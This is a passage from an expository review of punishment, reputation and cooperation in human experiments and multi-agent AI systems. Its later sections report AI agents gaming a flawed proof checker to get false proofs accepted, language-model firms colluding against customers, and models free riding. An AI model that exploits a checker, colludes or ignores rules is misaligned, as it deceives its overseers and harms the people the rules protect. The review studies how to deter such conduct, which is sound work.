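Each payment into the pool raised every offender's fine by 1. In nine groups, the pool fined only players who contributed nothing to the common project, and none of these groups settled on the pool. In the other nine, the pool also fined second-order free riders, who contributed to the project but not to the pool, and six of these groups settled on it. Paying in advance makes second-order free riders visible even when nobody else is cheating.

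If everyone cooperates, each player earns 1.5 with the pool and 2 with individual punishment, so maintaining this stability uses up a quarter of the gains from cooperation even when there is nobody to punish. The experiment left out bribery and the punishment of innocent players, two of the main dangers of giving an enforcer power.

### When people punish the generous

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in the worked example with 1,120 students at 16 sites around the world. At every site, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. At some sites, players punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders.

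With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Without punishment, students in Boston had contributed only 9.3 tokens, while those in Athens had contributed 6.4, slightly more than with it. At five of the 16 sites, punishment made no statistically significant difference.

Antisocial punishment weakens deterrence because only the difference between the two penalties matters. If contributors lose an average of E to punishment, the deterrence condition becomes

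dF − E > g.

Suppose free riding gains a player 12 tokens before punishment. If punishment then takes an average of 15 tokens from free riders and 6 from contributors, free riders still end up 3 tokens ahead of contributors. The ethical agent gives up the gain from cheating and still receives some of the punishment.

Revenge explains some antisocial punishment. Players who were punished in one round spent more on it in the next, even though they did not know who had punished them. Some players may also have wanted to push fairly high contributors to give even more. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, but a correlation across 16 groups of students cannot show what caused the differences.

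Unreliable punishment can increase antisocial punishment. In *The cost of noise* (2022), players' average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 units to 0.93 when punishment was very noisy. A central enforcer can reduce it. In later work by Fehr and a co-author, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions.

Players who punish cheats can also end up worse off. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 75% chance of another round. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2 or 3, while defecting took 1 from the other player. In some games, players could punish instead, which cost 1 unit and made the other player lose 4.

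The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of moves when cooperating gave the partner 2, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3, but it did not raise average payoffs. The players who earned the most rarely punished, and the top five never did when the benefit was 2. Having better partners probably doesn't fully explain this, because the top earners also responded differently when a partner defected. They usually defected in return, much like tit for tat, while the lowest earners tended to punish. Some of the punished players retaliated, which left both players worse off.

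*When Punishment Pays* objects that this experiment tests punishment in a setting where it isn't needed. With only two players, an agent can hurt a cheat simply by refusing to cooperate. In a larger group, that refusal hurts everyone, and only a separate penalty can single out the cheat. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) supports the point about pairs. It found that punishing a defector was no better at restoring cooperation than cooperating, and sometimes provoked retaliation. An ethical agent with a single partner should therefore generally stop cooperating with a cheat rather than impose a separate penalty.

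### Excluding a member the group needs

A group can punish a cheat by excluding it rather than fining it, but exclusion can hurt the other members if they need the cheat's help. In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated 90 agents that fight a stronger monster on each of 60 levels. An agent that hides recovers its strength while the others take the risks. After each victory, an elected leader distributes weapons and shields, and can deny them to agents that broke the agreed rules for fighting. An agent without weapons is then less useful to the group in the next fight.

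With no exclusion, unreliable agents took weapons they hardly used, and with long exclusions, too few agents had the equipment to fight. When every offence led to the same length of exclusion, the group progressed furthest with exclusions of about four levels. Adding one level for each repeat offence worked about as well and avoided the damage from setting the maximum length too high. Graduated exclusions are therefore most useful when designers do not know the right length in advance. Blackledge and colleagues explain their results mainly by who had weapons, so the simulation is weaker evidence that the threat of exclusion changes a cheat's behaviour.

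### May an ethical agent punish?

Fehr and Gächter argue that a pure altruist would never pay to reduce someone else's payoff. That is true if the punishment has no later effects, but an altruist might also count its future benefits. In the worked example, punishing A with four points destroys 16 tokens, 4 from the punishers and 12 from A. Each later round in which A contributes instead of free riding raises the group's total by 12. An agent that values everyone's payoff equally should therefore punish A if it expects this to make A contribute for at least two rounds. The benefit may go to strangers, as in the "altruistic punishment" that Elster (2005) describes, where a punished defector behaves better towards its next partner.

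An agent with a strict rule against harming others cannot use this calculation. It may respond to a cheat only in ways that don't harm others.

Withdrawing cooperation is the easiest response to defend, because in the donation game it leaves a defector with 0, no worse off than if the two agents had never met. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants refused to cooperate fully with a player that demanded an unfair share, although this lowered their own earnings as well as the extortioner's. In a public goods game, however, an agent that withdraws gains 12 tokens while each innocent member loses 8, so others may reasonably mistake that agent for another free rider.

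A fine deliberately makes its target worse off. Four points take only what A gained by free riding and leave it with 32 tokens, more than the 20 it would have had if nobody had contributed. But the tokens are destroyed, not returned to B, C and D, so a rule that lets victims recover their losses would not permit this fine. Fines are harder to justify when detection is imperfect. If others catch only half of all free riding, the fine must exceed 24 tokens to deter it, so each offender they catch is also punished for an offence that went undetected.

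Consent can change this judgement. Participants who joined the sanctioning group in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment knew that others could take their tokens, so a fine there resembles a penalty in a contract. The person or firm that an agent works for could likewise agree to penalties before the agent starts trading.

Reporting a cheat to an authority requires little of the agent and leaves the decision to someone else. The agent still shares responsibility for a penalty it could foresee, so it needs some reason to think the authority checks reports and punishes fairly. The authority's rules matter too. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which contributing made the group poorer. In one version, players still contributed 5.6 units a round when others could punish them, compared with 1.6 when nobody could. An agent that reported every low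 contributor in that game would help enforce a harmful rule.

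## Do AI agents enforce rules on one another?

In the experiments with people, each player decided whether to punish a cheat. Designers of artificial agents can make punishment more reliable by writing both the penalties and the duty to impose them into the system.

### Penalties written into the system

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extended a programming language so that designers can attach penalties to rules. Their example involves two software agents, Alice and Bob:

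1. A rule gives Alice three seconds to complete a task.
2. If Alice misses the deadline and there is no emergency, the system records that it owes a fine.
3. Another rule then gives Bob two seconds to collect the fine.
4. If Bob fails to collect it, the system orders Bob's removal.

The last step deals with second-order free riders, because Bob loses its place if it doesn't penalize Alice. But the language only determines which penalties are due, so another agent or part of the system has to carry them out, including removing Bob. However many enforcers a designer adds, the last one has to do its job without the threat of a penalty.

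Yan and colleagues applied the language to control software for a small yoghurt-bottling plant, assuming that the agents in charge of penalties always impose them. If a valve keeps filling bottles inaccurately, the agent running that filling station corrects the valve's flow estimate. After three errors in a row, it orders a cleaning cycle, and after five, the plant can stop sending orders to the station. The first two responses repair unintended faults and would hardly deter an agent that profited from underfilling bottles, though losing orders might. The researchers left testing in the physical plant for future work.

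*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested written penalties on language models. Two models ran rival firms that repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can collude by dividing the goods between them, which reduces competition at their customers' expense. One program checked public market results for signs of collusion, and another imposed penalties listed in a published rulebook.

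Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without any rules and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with penalties. A ban written into the models' prompts made no reliable difference. Both firms gained from colluding, so neither had a reason to punish the other, and enforcement had to come from outside.

### A boycott by the agents that comply

Sometimes nobody has the power to redesign, fine or remove an agent that breaks the rules. For such cases, *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the agents that already follow the rules boycott those that don't. In one of its simulations, five agents pick apples from trees that die if agents take too many. A rule limits each agent to three apples at a time. Four agents obey it, but the fifth takes up to five.

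A detector identifies the cheat, and each obedient agent learns to maximise

own reward − B × average reward of the detected cheats.

The weight B determines how much of its own harvest an agent will give up to reduce the cheat's, for instance by going after apples the cheat wants. The table shows the average number of apples collected per game.

| B | Each obedient agent | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no boycott) | 976.0 | 1,063.3 |
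| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 |

If all five agents obey, each collects 984.7 apples. An agent that cheats gains about 79 apples without a boycott and loses 93 when B is 1. When B is 1, the four obedient agents give up 106 apples between them to take 172 from the cheat, or about 1.6 for each apple they give up. This is less effective than in the punishment games in the last section, where each token spent removed three.

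The boycott also has a second-order free rider problem. An agent could obey the three-apple rule but set its own B to zero and keep more apples while the others restrained the cheat. Sun and colleagues assume that at least 80% of agents comply, and they acknowledge that the burden of boycotting could reduce this share.

The boycott was already a weak deterrent at that limit. In a version with ten agents and B set to 2, an agent collected 728 apples if everyone obeyed and 481 if it alone cheated. If one other agent was already cheating, it collected 683 by obeying and 678 by cheating too. The detector in these simulations also made no mistakes, because it only had to count apples.

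### Language models with the power to punish

Sun and colleagues trained their agents to boycott. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models punish without such training. They gave the models the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group with sanctions and one without. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a member could, as before, spend one token to take 3 from another member or give another member 1.

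The prompts gave the agents no goal, and the agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could recognise a past offender. The researchers tested seven models in early 2025. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers ran one of these, o3-mini, at three levels of effort.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
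|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

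The four non-reasoning models contributed more than the reasoning models and never free rode. The reasoning model o1-mini increasingly avoided sanctions and eventually stopped contributing. One of its explanations was that a group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. By contrast, o3-mini at medium effort, also a reasoning model, always chose sanctions and kept contributing about 11 tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

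Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people had punished 1.66 times for each reward. Rewards have the advantage of only moving tokens between members, while each punishment destroys four. Rewards can also deter free riding, but this takes many more tokens than punishment. In a group of seven, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its own, and six tokens spent on punishment would cancel that gain. To cancel it with rewards, the members would have to give every contributor, in every round, over 15 tokens more than they gave the free rider.

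Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. Their experiment cannot settle this for the most cooperative models, because those models' groups had no free riders to punish. Placing one persistent free rider among six Llama agents would be a better test.

### Why punishment failed in Qwen's groups

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), Teo had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, play the four-player game from the last section. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Among people, it had raised them by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2.

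One reason was that punishment was poorly targeted. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. Among people, some punishment of generous players is revenge, but Qwen agents that had just been punished were no more likely than others to punish in the next round. Two of the three sizes that punished generosity did so from the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

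Teo also tried calling the penalty a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". The wording made no consistent difference, so Teo concludes that contributions fell because of the sanction's economic cost. The test makes it unlikely that the word "punishment" caused the drop, but it does not show that the cost was the reason.

Another possible reason is that punishment had less to prevent. People's contributions usually fall as the game goes on, and punishment helps mostly by stopping that fall. Qwen's contributions held steady or rose without punishment, ending between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens. Teo argues that the models choose a way of playing that suits the type of game and then hardly adjust it. Such an agent would learn little from a fine, even a correctly targeted one.

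The software counted any model's answer it could not read as "no punishment", so the agents may have punished more than the figures show.

Other models don't follow the human pattern either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a public goods game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. The study also concludes that costly punishment "inverts the institution it models". Designers therefore can't assume that a penalty that worked on people will also work on language models.

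### Agreeing on a rule in a simulated fishery

Agents that punish the wrong targets may lack a shared idea of what counts as cheating. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let agents develop a shared idea in a simulated fishery. The agents share a stock of fish that breeds between rounds. In each round they choose how hard to fish, eat a fixed amount, can pay to punish one another, and help set a rule for the next round. An agent starves if its savings run out, and overfishing can leave no fish for anyone.

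The researchers first used ten simple programs. In each round, every program picks another at random and inspects it with probability m. If the other's catch is over the group's limit, the inspector punishes it with probability p, losing γ to make the offender lose β. On average, one program picks the offender each round, so the offender's expected penalty is at most mpβ. For example, if programs inspect half the time, punish half the violations they find and impose a penalty of 10, an overfishing program loses at most 2.5 a round on average. When the researchers switched punishment off in round 15, cooperation collapsed faster and the fish ran out sooner.

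Language models then ran the same fishery. They proposed and voted on rules in ordinary language, and decided for themselves whom to punish. They could also see how others were doing and imitate those who did well. To find out what kept a group going, the researchers removed the vote, the imitation or both. Groups lasted an average of 27 rounds with only the vote, 18 with only imitation and 16 with neither, out of a maximum of 50.

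Groups that started out selfish did especially well with only the vote, lasting 38 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents that can imitate others may copy whoever is catching the most in the short term. An explicit rule therefore seems to help language models restrain themselves. But no version removed only punishment, so the evidence that punishment protects the fishery comes only from the simple programs.

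### Raising the alarm without the power to punish

In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in September 2026, agents had a clear rule but no way to enforce it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) and *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describe how 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read every accepted proof. Their instructions banned cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

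The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them discovered a flaw in the automatic checker. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to get false proofs accepted for the other 34. According to both reports, 38 agents knew about the flaw. Nine of them cheated readily, five joined in after hesitating, and 24, nearly two thirds, raised the alarm. Another 62 agents never noticed the flaw.

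Competition helps explain why the five gave in. A problem closed as soon as the checker accepted a proof, so an agent working honestly could lose it to a cheat that had done far less work. Some agents also concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff, because false proofs kept passing.

Nobody had told the 24 agents to police the others. They warned other agents in private and in public, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the checker. Some asked the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. But they could not remove a false proof, block a cheater or impose a penalty, and nobody was reading the complaints as they arrived.

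One agent stopped work in protest. Withdrawing from a defector in the donation game deprives it of 2 units a round. In a race, however, an agent that withdraws leaves more problems for the cheats to claim. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents a way to settle disputes and impose penalties that increase with repeated offences.

The experiment is good evidence that language-model agents can object to cheating without being asked. It is weaker evidence of how often they will, because the counts come from one group of agents running the same model. One objector also suspected that its behaviour was being tested, which may have influenced what it did. Complaining requires little sacrifice, and the experiment did not test whether the 24 would have given up some of their own credit to punish the cheats.

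### When nobody takes responsibility

Agents that can stop something harmful may still leave it to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams where no agent was trying to cheat. They asked five Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. Either a single agent built it, or a manager divided the work among eight coders that all ran the same model.

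The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those written by an agent working alone. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for two other models. Coders on teams often tested only their own part. If they found that the whole program was missing patients, they were less likely than an agent working alone to fix it. In a statistical analysis, whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the overall gap.

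Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to act when others could. It resembles second-order free riding, except that these coders gained nothing by ignoring a dangerous program. They were following their assignments, so rewarding them more for intervening might help less than making it part of someone's job.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points, but the effect varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable arrangement.

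The same combination worked best in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. In that task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

A safety lead has the authority that the objectors in DeepMind's experiment lacked, but the other coders had no reason to resist it. If the lead had to police agents that profited from cheating, it would also need a penalty that deterred them.

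### What counts as a penalty for software?

A fine may not deter an AI agent, which may have no use for money. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe penalties that reduce an agent's reward, remove some of its abilities or exclude it from dealing with others.

Reducing the reward works on agents that are still learning. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation of learning programs that set prices, where a large enough penalty for charging above the market average almost eliminated collusion. A program that has finished learning will not learn from a lower score, but it can still respond if it considers future penalties when it chooses, as a language model might after reading the rules in its prompt.

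Taking away an agent's access can limit the damage even if the agent doesn't change its behavior in response. A platform might disable the agent's tools, memory or messages, restrict it to small deals, or suspend it. In the swap described at the start, a ban would stop the buyer's program from cheating another seller, even if the program couldn't understand why it was banned.

If a program neither learns nor anticipates penalties, deterrence has to work through its owner. An owner who loses more in fines or business than the buyer program gains by cheating has a reason to replace it. But Idowu and colleagues warn that the cause of an agent's behaviour can be very hard to trace, and that fining the owner may be unfair if nobody programmed the agent to cheat.

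An owner can also escape a ban by bringing the same program back under a new name. Suppose a ban would cost a cheat F in lost business, but its owner can re-enter the market for k. The ban then costs at most k, so the condition for deterrence from the last section becomes

d × min(F, k) > g,

where g is the gain from cheating and d is the chance of detection. In the donation game, k therefore has to be more than 2 if others detect half of all cheating, however long the ban. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the market would have to make entry expensive. An entry fee above 2 would restore deterrence, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. A deposit that the market returns to agents with a clean record would be less of a burden on them.

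Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention proposals to give each agent a permanent cryptographic identity, which others could check and nobody could forge. This would stop a cheat from posing as another agent, but its owner might still obtain a second identity or run a different program under the first. Linking each identity to a legally registered owner would make both tricks easier to trace.

Even then, someone has to decide when a modified program counts as a new agent. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who changes 1% of a banned model's parameters and releases it under a new name to escape its record. But a developer who had fixed the model would also release a modified version, and developers would have less reason to fix banned models if the ban carried over.

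## Can reputation and choice of partner protect ethical agents?

Banning a cheat requires an authority, but reputation can work without one, because each agent can look at a partner's record and decide whether to help. Under what game theorists call indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others, so an agent that gives something up for one partner gets its return from another.

### How much agents must know

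In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled this with a donation game in which the same two agents almost never meet twice. In each round, an agent is equally likely to be the donor, who decides whether to help, or the recipient. An agent's record is good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. A "discriminator" helps unless it knows the recipient has a bad record.

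Suppose everyone is a discriminator and knows a given partner's record with probability q. A donor that refuses to help saves c, but has a bad record until its next turn as donor. In a long game, it will be a recipient once in the meantime, on average. Its partner then knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds b. The refusal costs qb on average, so helping pays if qb > c, or

q > c/b.

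With b = 2 and c = 1, agents must know more than half of their partners' records. The condition is the same as for tit for tat, except that the chance of knowing a partner's record replaces the chance of meeting again.

The game also has to last long enough, because an agent that leaves early may escape the consequences. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 3 if everyone knows every record and 5 if q = 3/4. There must also be enough discriminators, because only they respond to a bad record. In a long game, their share of the population, x, must satisfy xqb > c, so at q = 3/4 they must make up more than two thirds.

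Reputation sustains cooperation less well in large groups. In simulations where about ten agents saw each act, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, even though the recipient of help gained ten times what the donor gave up.

A high average q may not be enough if cheats can tell when others are watching. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) distinguishes public acts, which always affect reputation, from private ones, which do so only occasionally. If others learn of one private act in ten, an agent that refuses to help in private saves 1 and loses 0.2 on average. A selfish agent will therefore help only in public.

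### Why a simple score fails

Nowak and Sigmund's score counts every refusal as bad, including a refusal to help a cheat. If q is three quarters, a discriminator that turns away a known cheat saves 1 but loses an average of 1.5 in later help, so it would do better to help. Whenever q is high enough for an agent to gain by helping, it gains by helping everyone, whatever their records. A self-interested agent then has no reason to refuse cheats, and if nobody refuses them, cheats have no reason to reform.

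As a result, the simulations cycled endlessly. Discriminators drove out defectors, unconditional cooperators then spread by chance among the discriminators, and defectors returned to exploit the unconditional cooperators. Cooperation lasted much longer when the researchers left out unconditional cooperators, which supports Danielson's complaint that such agents allow defectors to survive.

Bad records also spread. If A refuses to help a cheat, B may see only that A refused someone, and so refuse A. C then refuses B for the same reason. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) calls a bad image under this rule "contagious". One accidental refusal between honest agents can start the same chain. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later models in which scoring could not keep cooperation stable once agents made such errors.

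### Rules that excuse justified refusals

The obvious fix is to make an agent's reputation depend on whom it refused to help. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule under which agents start in good standing and lose it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later systematically searched 4,096 candidate strategies and found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable.

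Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that all eight share:

- A good agent helps other good agents and keeps its good record by doing so.
- An agent that refuses to help a good agent gets a bad record.
- A good agent can refuse to help a bad one without harming its own record.
- A bad agent can restore its record by helping a good one.

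The eight differ on other points, such as whether helping a cheat counts as good. The table compares the record a donor gets for each act under the simple score and under two of the eight, simple standing and stern judging.

| Donor's act | Simple score | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
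| Refuses a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Under either of the last two rules, turning away a cheat saves 1 and does no harm to an agent's record. Both rules also tolerate some mistakes. Suppose each assessment is wrong with probability μ. An agent then gets a good record with probability 1 − μ if it helps a good partner and μ if it refuses. Helping raises the chance of a good record by 1 − 2μ, and a good record is worth b, so Glynatsi and colleagues' condition for stable cooperation becomes (1 − 2μ)b > c. In the running example, cooperation is stable only if fewer than a quarter of assessments are wrong.

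*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that stern judging emerges under simulated natural selection. Under this norm, an agent that always helps gets a bad record each time it helps a cheat, and others will then refuse to help it. This stops unconditional cooperators from leaving others to refuse cheats, but it also means that an agent can lose its good reputation by following its ethics. Under simple standing, helping a cheat doesn't damage an agent's record, though the agent still loses whatever it gives the cheat.

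In simulations described in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), artificial agents that started out always defecting learned to follow each of the eight strategies. The strategies can last if agents give future payoffs a weight greater than c/b.

### When observers disagree

All of this assumes that everyone agrees about who is good. Suppose A sees C cheat and therefore refuses to help C. B missed the cheating and thinks C is good, so B concludes that A is bad for refusing. When B later refuses to help A, anyone who still thinks well of A will think worse of B. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how disagreements multiply in this way, since each one affects how observers judge the agent's later actions.

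Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight stop being stable when observers can misperceive what they see. Even when one did take hold, cooperation could fall considerably. According to *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), stern judging is often the best of the eight in models with public records, but it is very inefficient in most models with private opinions. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) notes that another of the eight, called judging, can break a population into many hostile groups.

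The table suggests why stern judging suffers so much. If A and B disagree about C and A follows the rule, B will think A did wrong whether A helped C or refused. Under simple standing, B can object only if A refused. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports a proof that simple standing can stay stable when opinions are private and observers make errors, whereas stern judging cannot. Simple standing, the more forgiving rule, is therefore safer where agents keep their own records.

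Researchers have also proposed changing how reputations are recorded. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* suggests leaving a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient's is bad, so that donors are neither rewarded nor penalized for refusing to help a cheat. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* recommends graded scores instead of a simple good-or-bad label.

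Software agents can remove these disagreements more easily, because they can all consult one shared register. But a false entry will then give an honest agent a bad reputation with everyone.

### Selfish agents that want to be chosen

In these models, agents meet at random. If agents can choose their partners, a cheat also risks being left with no partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether partner choice would make selfish learners cooperate.

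Each agent learned by reinforcement from its own payoff alone. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move and picked one agent to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with. The chosen agent could not refuse. Players received 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it received 4 and its partner received 0.

When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. When agents could choose, their behaviour changed in four phases:

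1. The agents had not yet learned to choose well, so a good record brought them nothing, and they all defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they learned to pick partners that had cooperated, and mostly exploited them. But cooperators now played more games, so cooperating began to pay.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against exploiters, and exploitation fell steeply.
4. By about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played much like tit for tat.

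The third phase was essential, because partner choice at first only helped cheats find victims. Agents that retaliated were also chosen less often in the next round, because others could see that they had defected but not why. The simple score has the same flaw. Unconditional cooperators never had this problem, and they earned the most during the third phase while others did the punishing.

The result may be less favorable to generous agents in other games. In this one, a cheated partner received 0, the same as an agent that nobody had chosen, so being chosen by cheats did no harm. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each payoff. Without the added 1, a cooperator would lose 1 whenever a cheat chose it.

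### Moral agents that choose cheats

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, put moral agents into nearly the same game. Each population had 16 agents of nine types. One type was selfish, and four were the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents from the researchers' earlier experiment with pairs. The other four had the opposite goals:

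- The anti-utilitarian agent tried to minimise the total payoff.
- The malicious deontological agent gained 5 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.
- The inequality agent wanted the two payoffs to be as unequal as possible.
- The aggressive agent gained 5 whenever it defected.

The researchers tested nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type. They ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

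Cooperation reached about 70% where utilitarian or kind agents were the majority, and about 60% where deontological agents were. It was lower with a majority of equality agents and lowest with a majority of anti-utilitarian agents. Selfish agents mostly defected in nearly every population, but equality agents influenced them the most. Where equality agents were the majority, they cooperated about 40% of the time, and the selfish agent learned to cooperate about as often. Among utilitarian agents, which cooperated far more, the selfish agent cooperated only 10% of the time.

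The prosocial types generally earned less in the game than the selfish and antisocial ones, and deontological agents earned the least. The deontological agents cooperated almost all the time but preferred to play with anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which exploited them.

This happens because their only reward is a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The simulation made every agent move at random 5% of the time, so even an agent that had learned its rule perfectly defected by accident in 2.5% of games. Its average reward was therefore −5 × 0.025 = −0.125 if it chose a cooperator. If it chose a defector, it could not break its rule, so its reward was always 0. The average penalty for choosing cooperators was larger early in training, when the agent still defected often, so it had a strong reason to learn to avoid them.

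It got a payoff of 0 when cheated and could have had 3 from a cooperator, but payoffs did not count towards its reward. The other prosocial agents also had weak reasons to choose well, as the next table shows. It gives the highest reward each agent could get from a partner that repeats its last move, ignoring accidents.

| Agent | Partner that cooperates | Partner that defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 |
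| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 |

Only the selfish and utilitarian agents gain by finding a cooperator. This helps explain why selfish agents did not become unpopular despite often defecting, and why they kept defecting while the purely selfish agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment stopped. Those agents had learned to punish exploiters, but here a selfish agent could always find a moral agent that did not retaliate and was indifferent to being exploited.

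A designer could make the deontological agent look for cooperators by adding its ordinary payoff to its reward, which would also have taught it to defend itself in the earlier experiment. Alternatively, the designer could reward it for keeping the rule. An agent that gained 5 for cooperating with a cooperator would seek out chances to do so, whereas one that only loses 5 for breaking the rule avoids any situation in which it might break it. The malicious deontological agent, whose rule did take the form of a reward, learned to seek out cooperators.

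### Reputation among language models

Language-model agents can read a partner's record in words and reason about it, but reputation has still not worked well for them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game.

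With reputation, models changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in its last three rounds. In a second version, they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, which they would need to tell a justified refusal from cheating. With repetition, they kept the same partner. With mediation, they voted for a published program that would move for everyone who delegated to it, and could cooperate only if every model delegated. With contracts, they voted for payments between players that depended on what each player did. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

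| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Reputation did poorly even though the models had enough information about their partners. The benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma was the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to each payoff. Models saw their partner's recent record every time, well above the threshold of one half, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation could have sustained full cooperation. But exceeding the threshold only means that cooperation can last once agents reward good records, and these models did not. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80–100%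 of the time.

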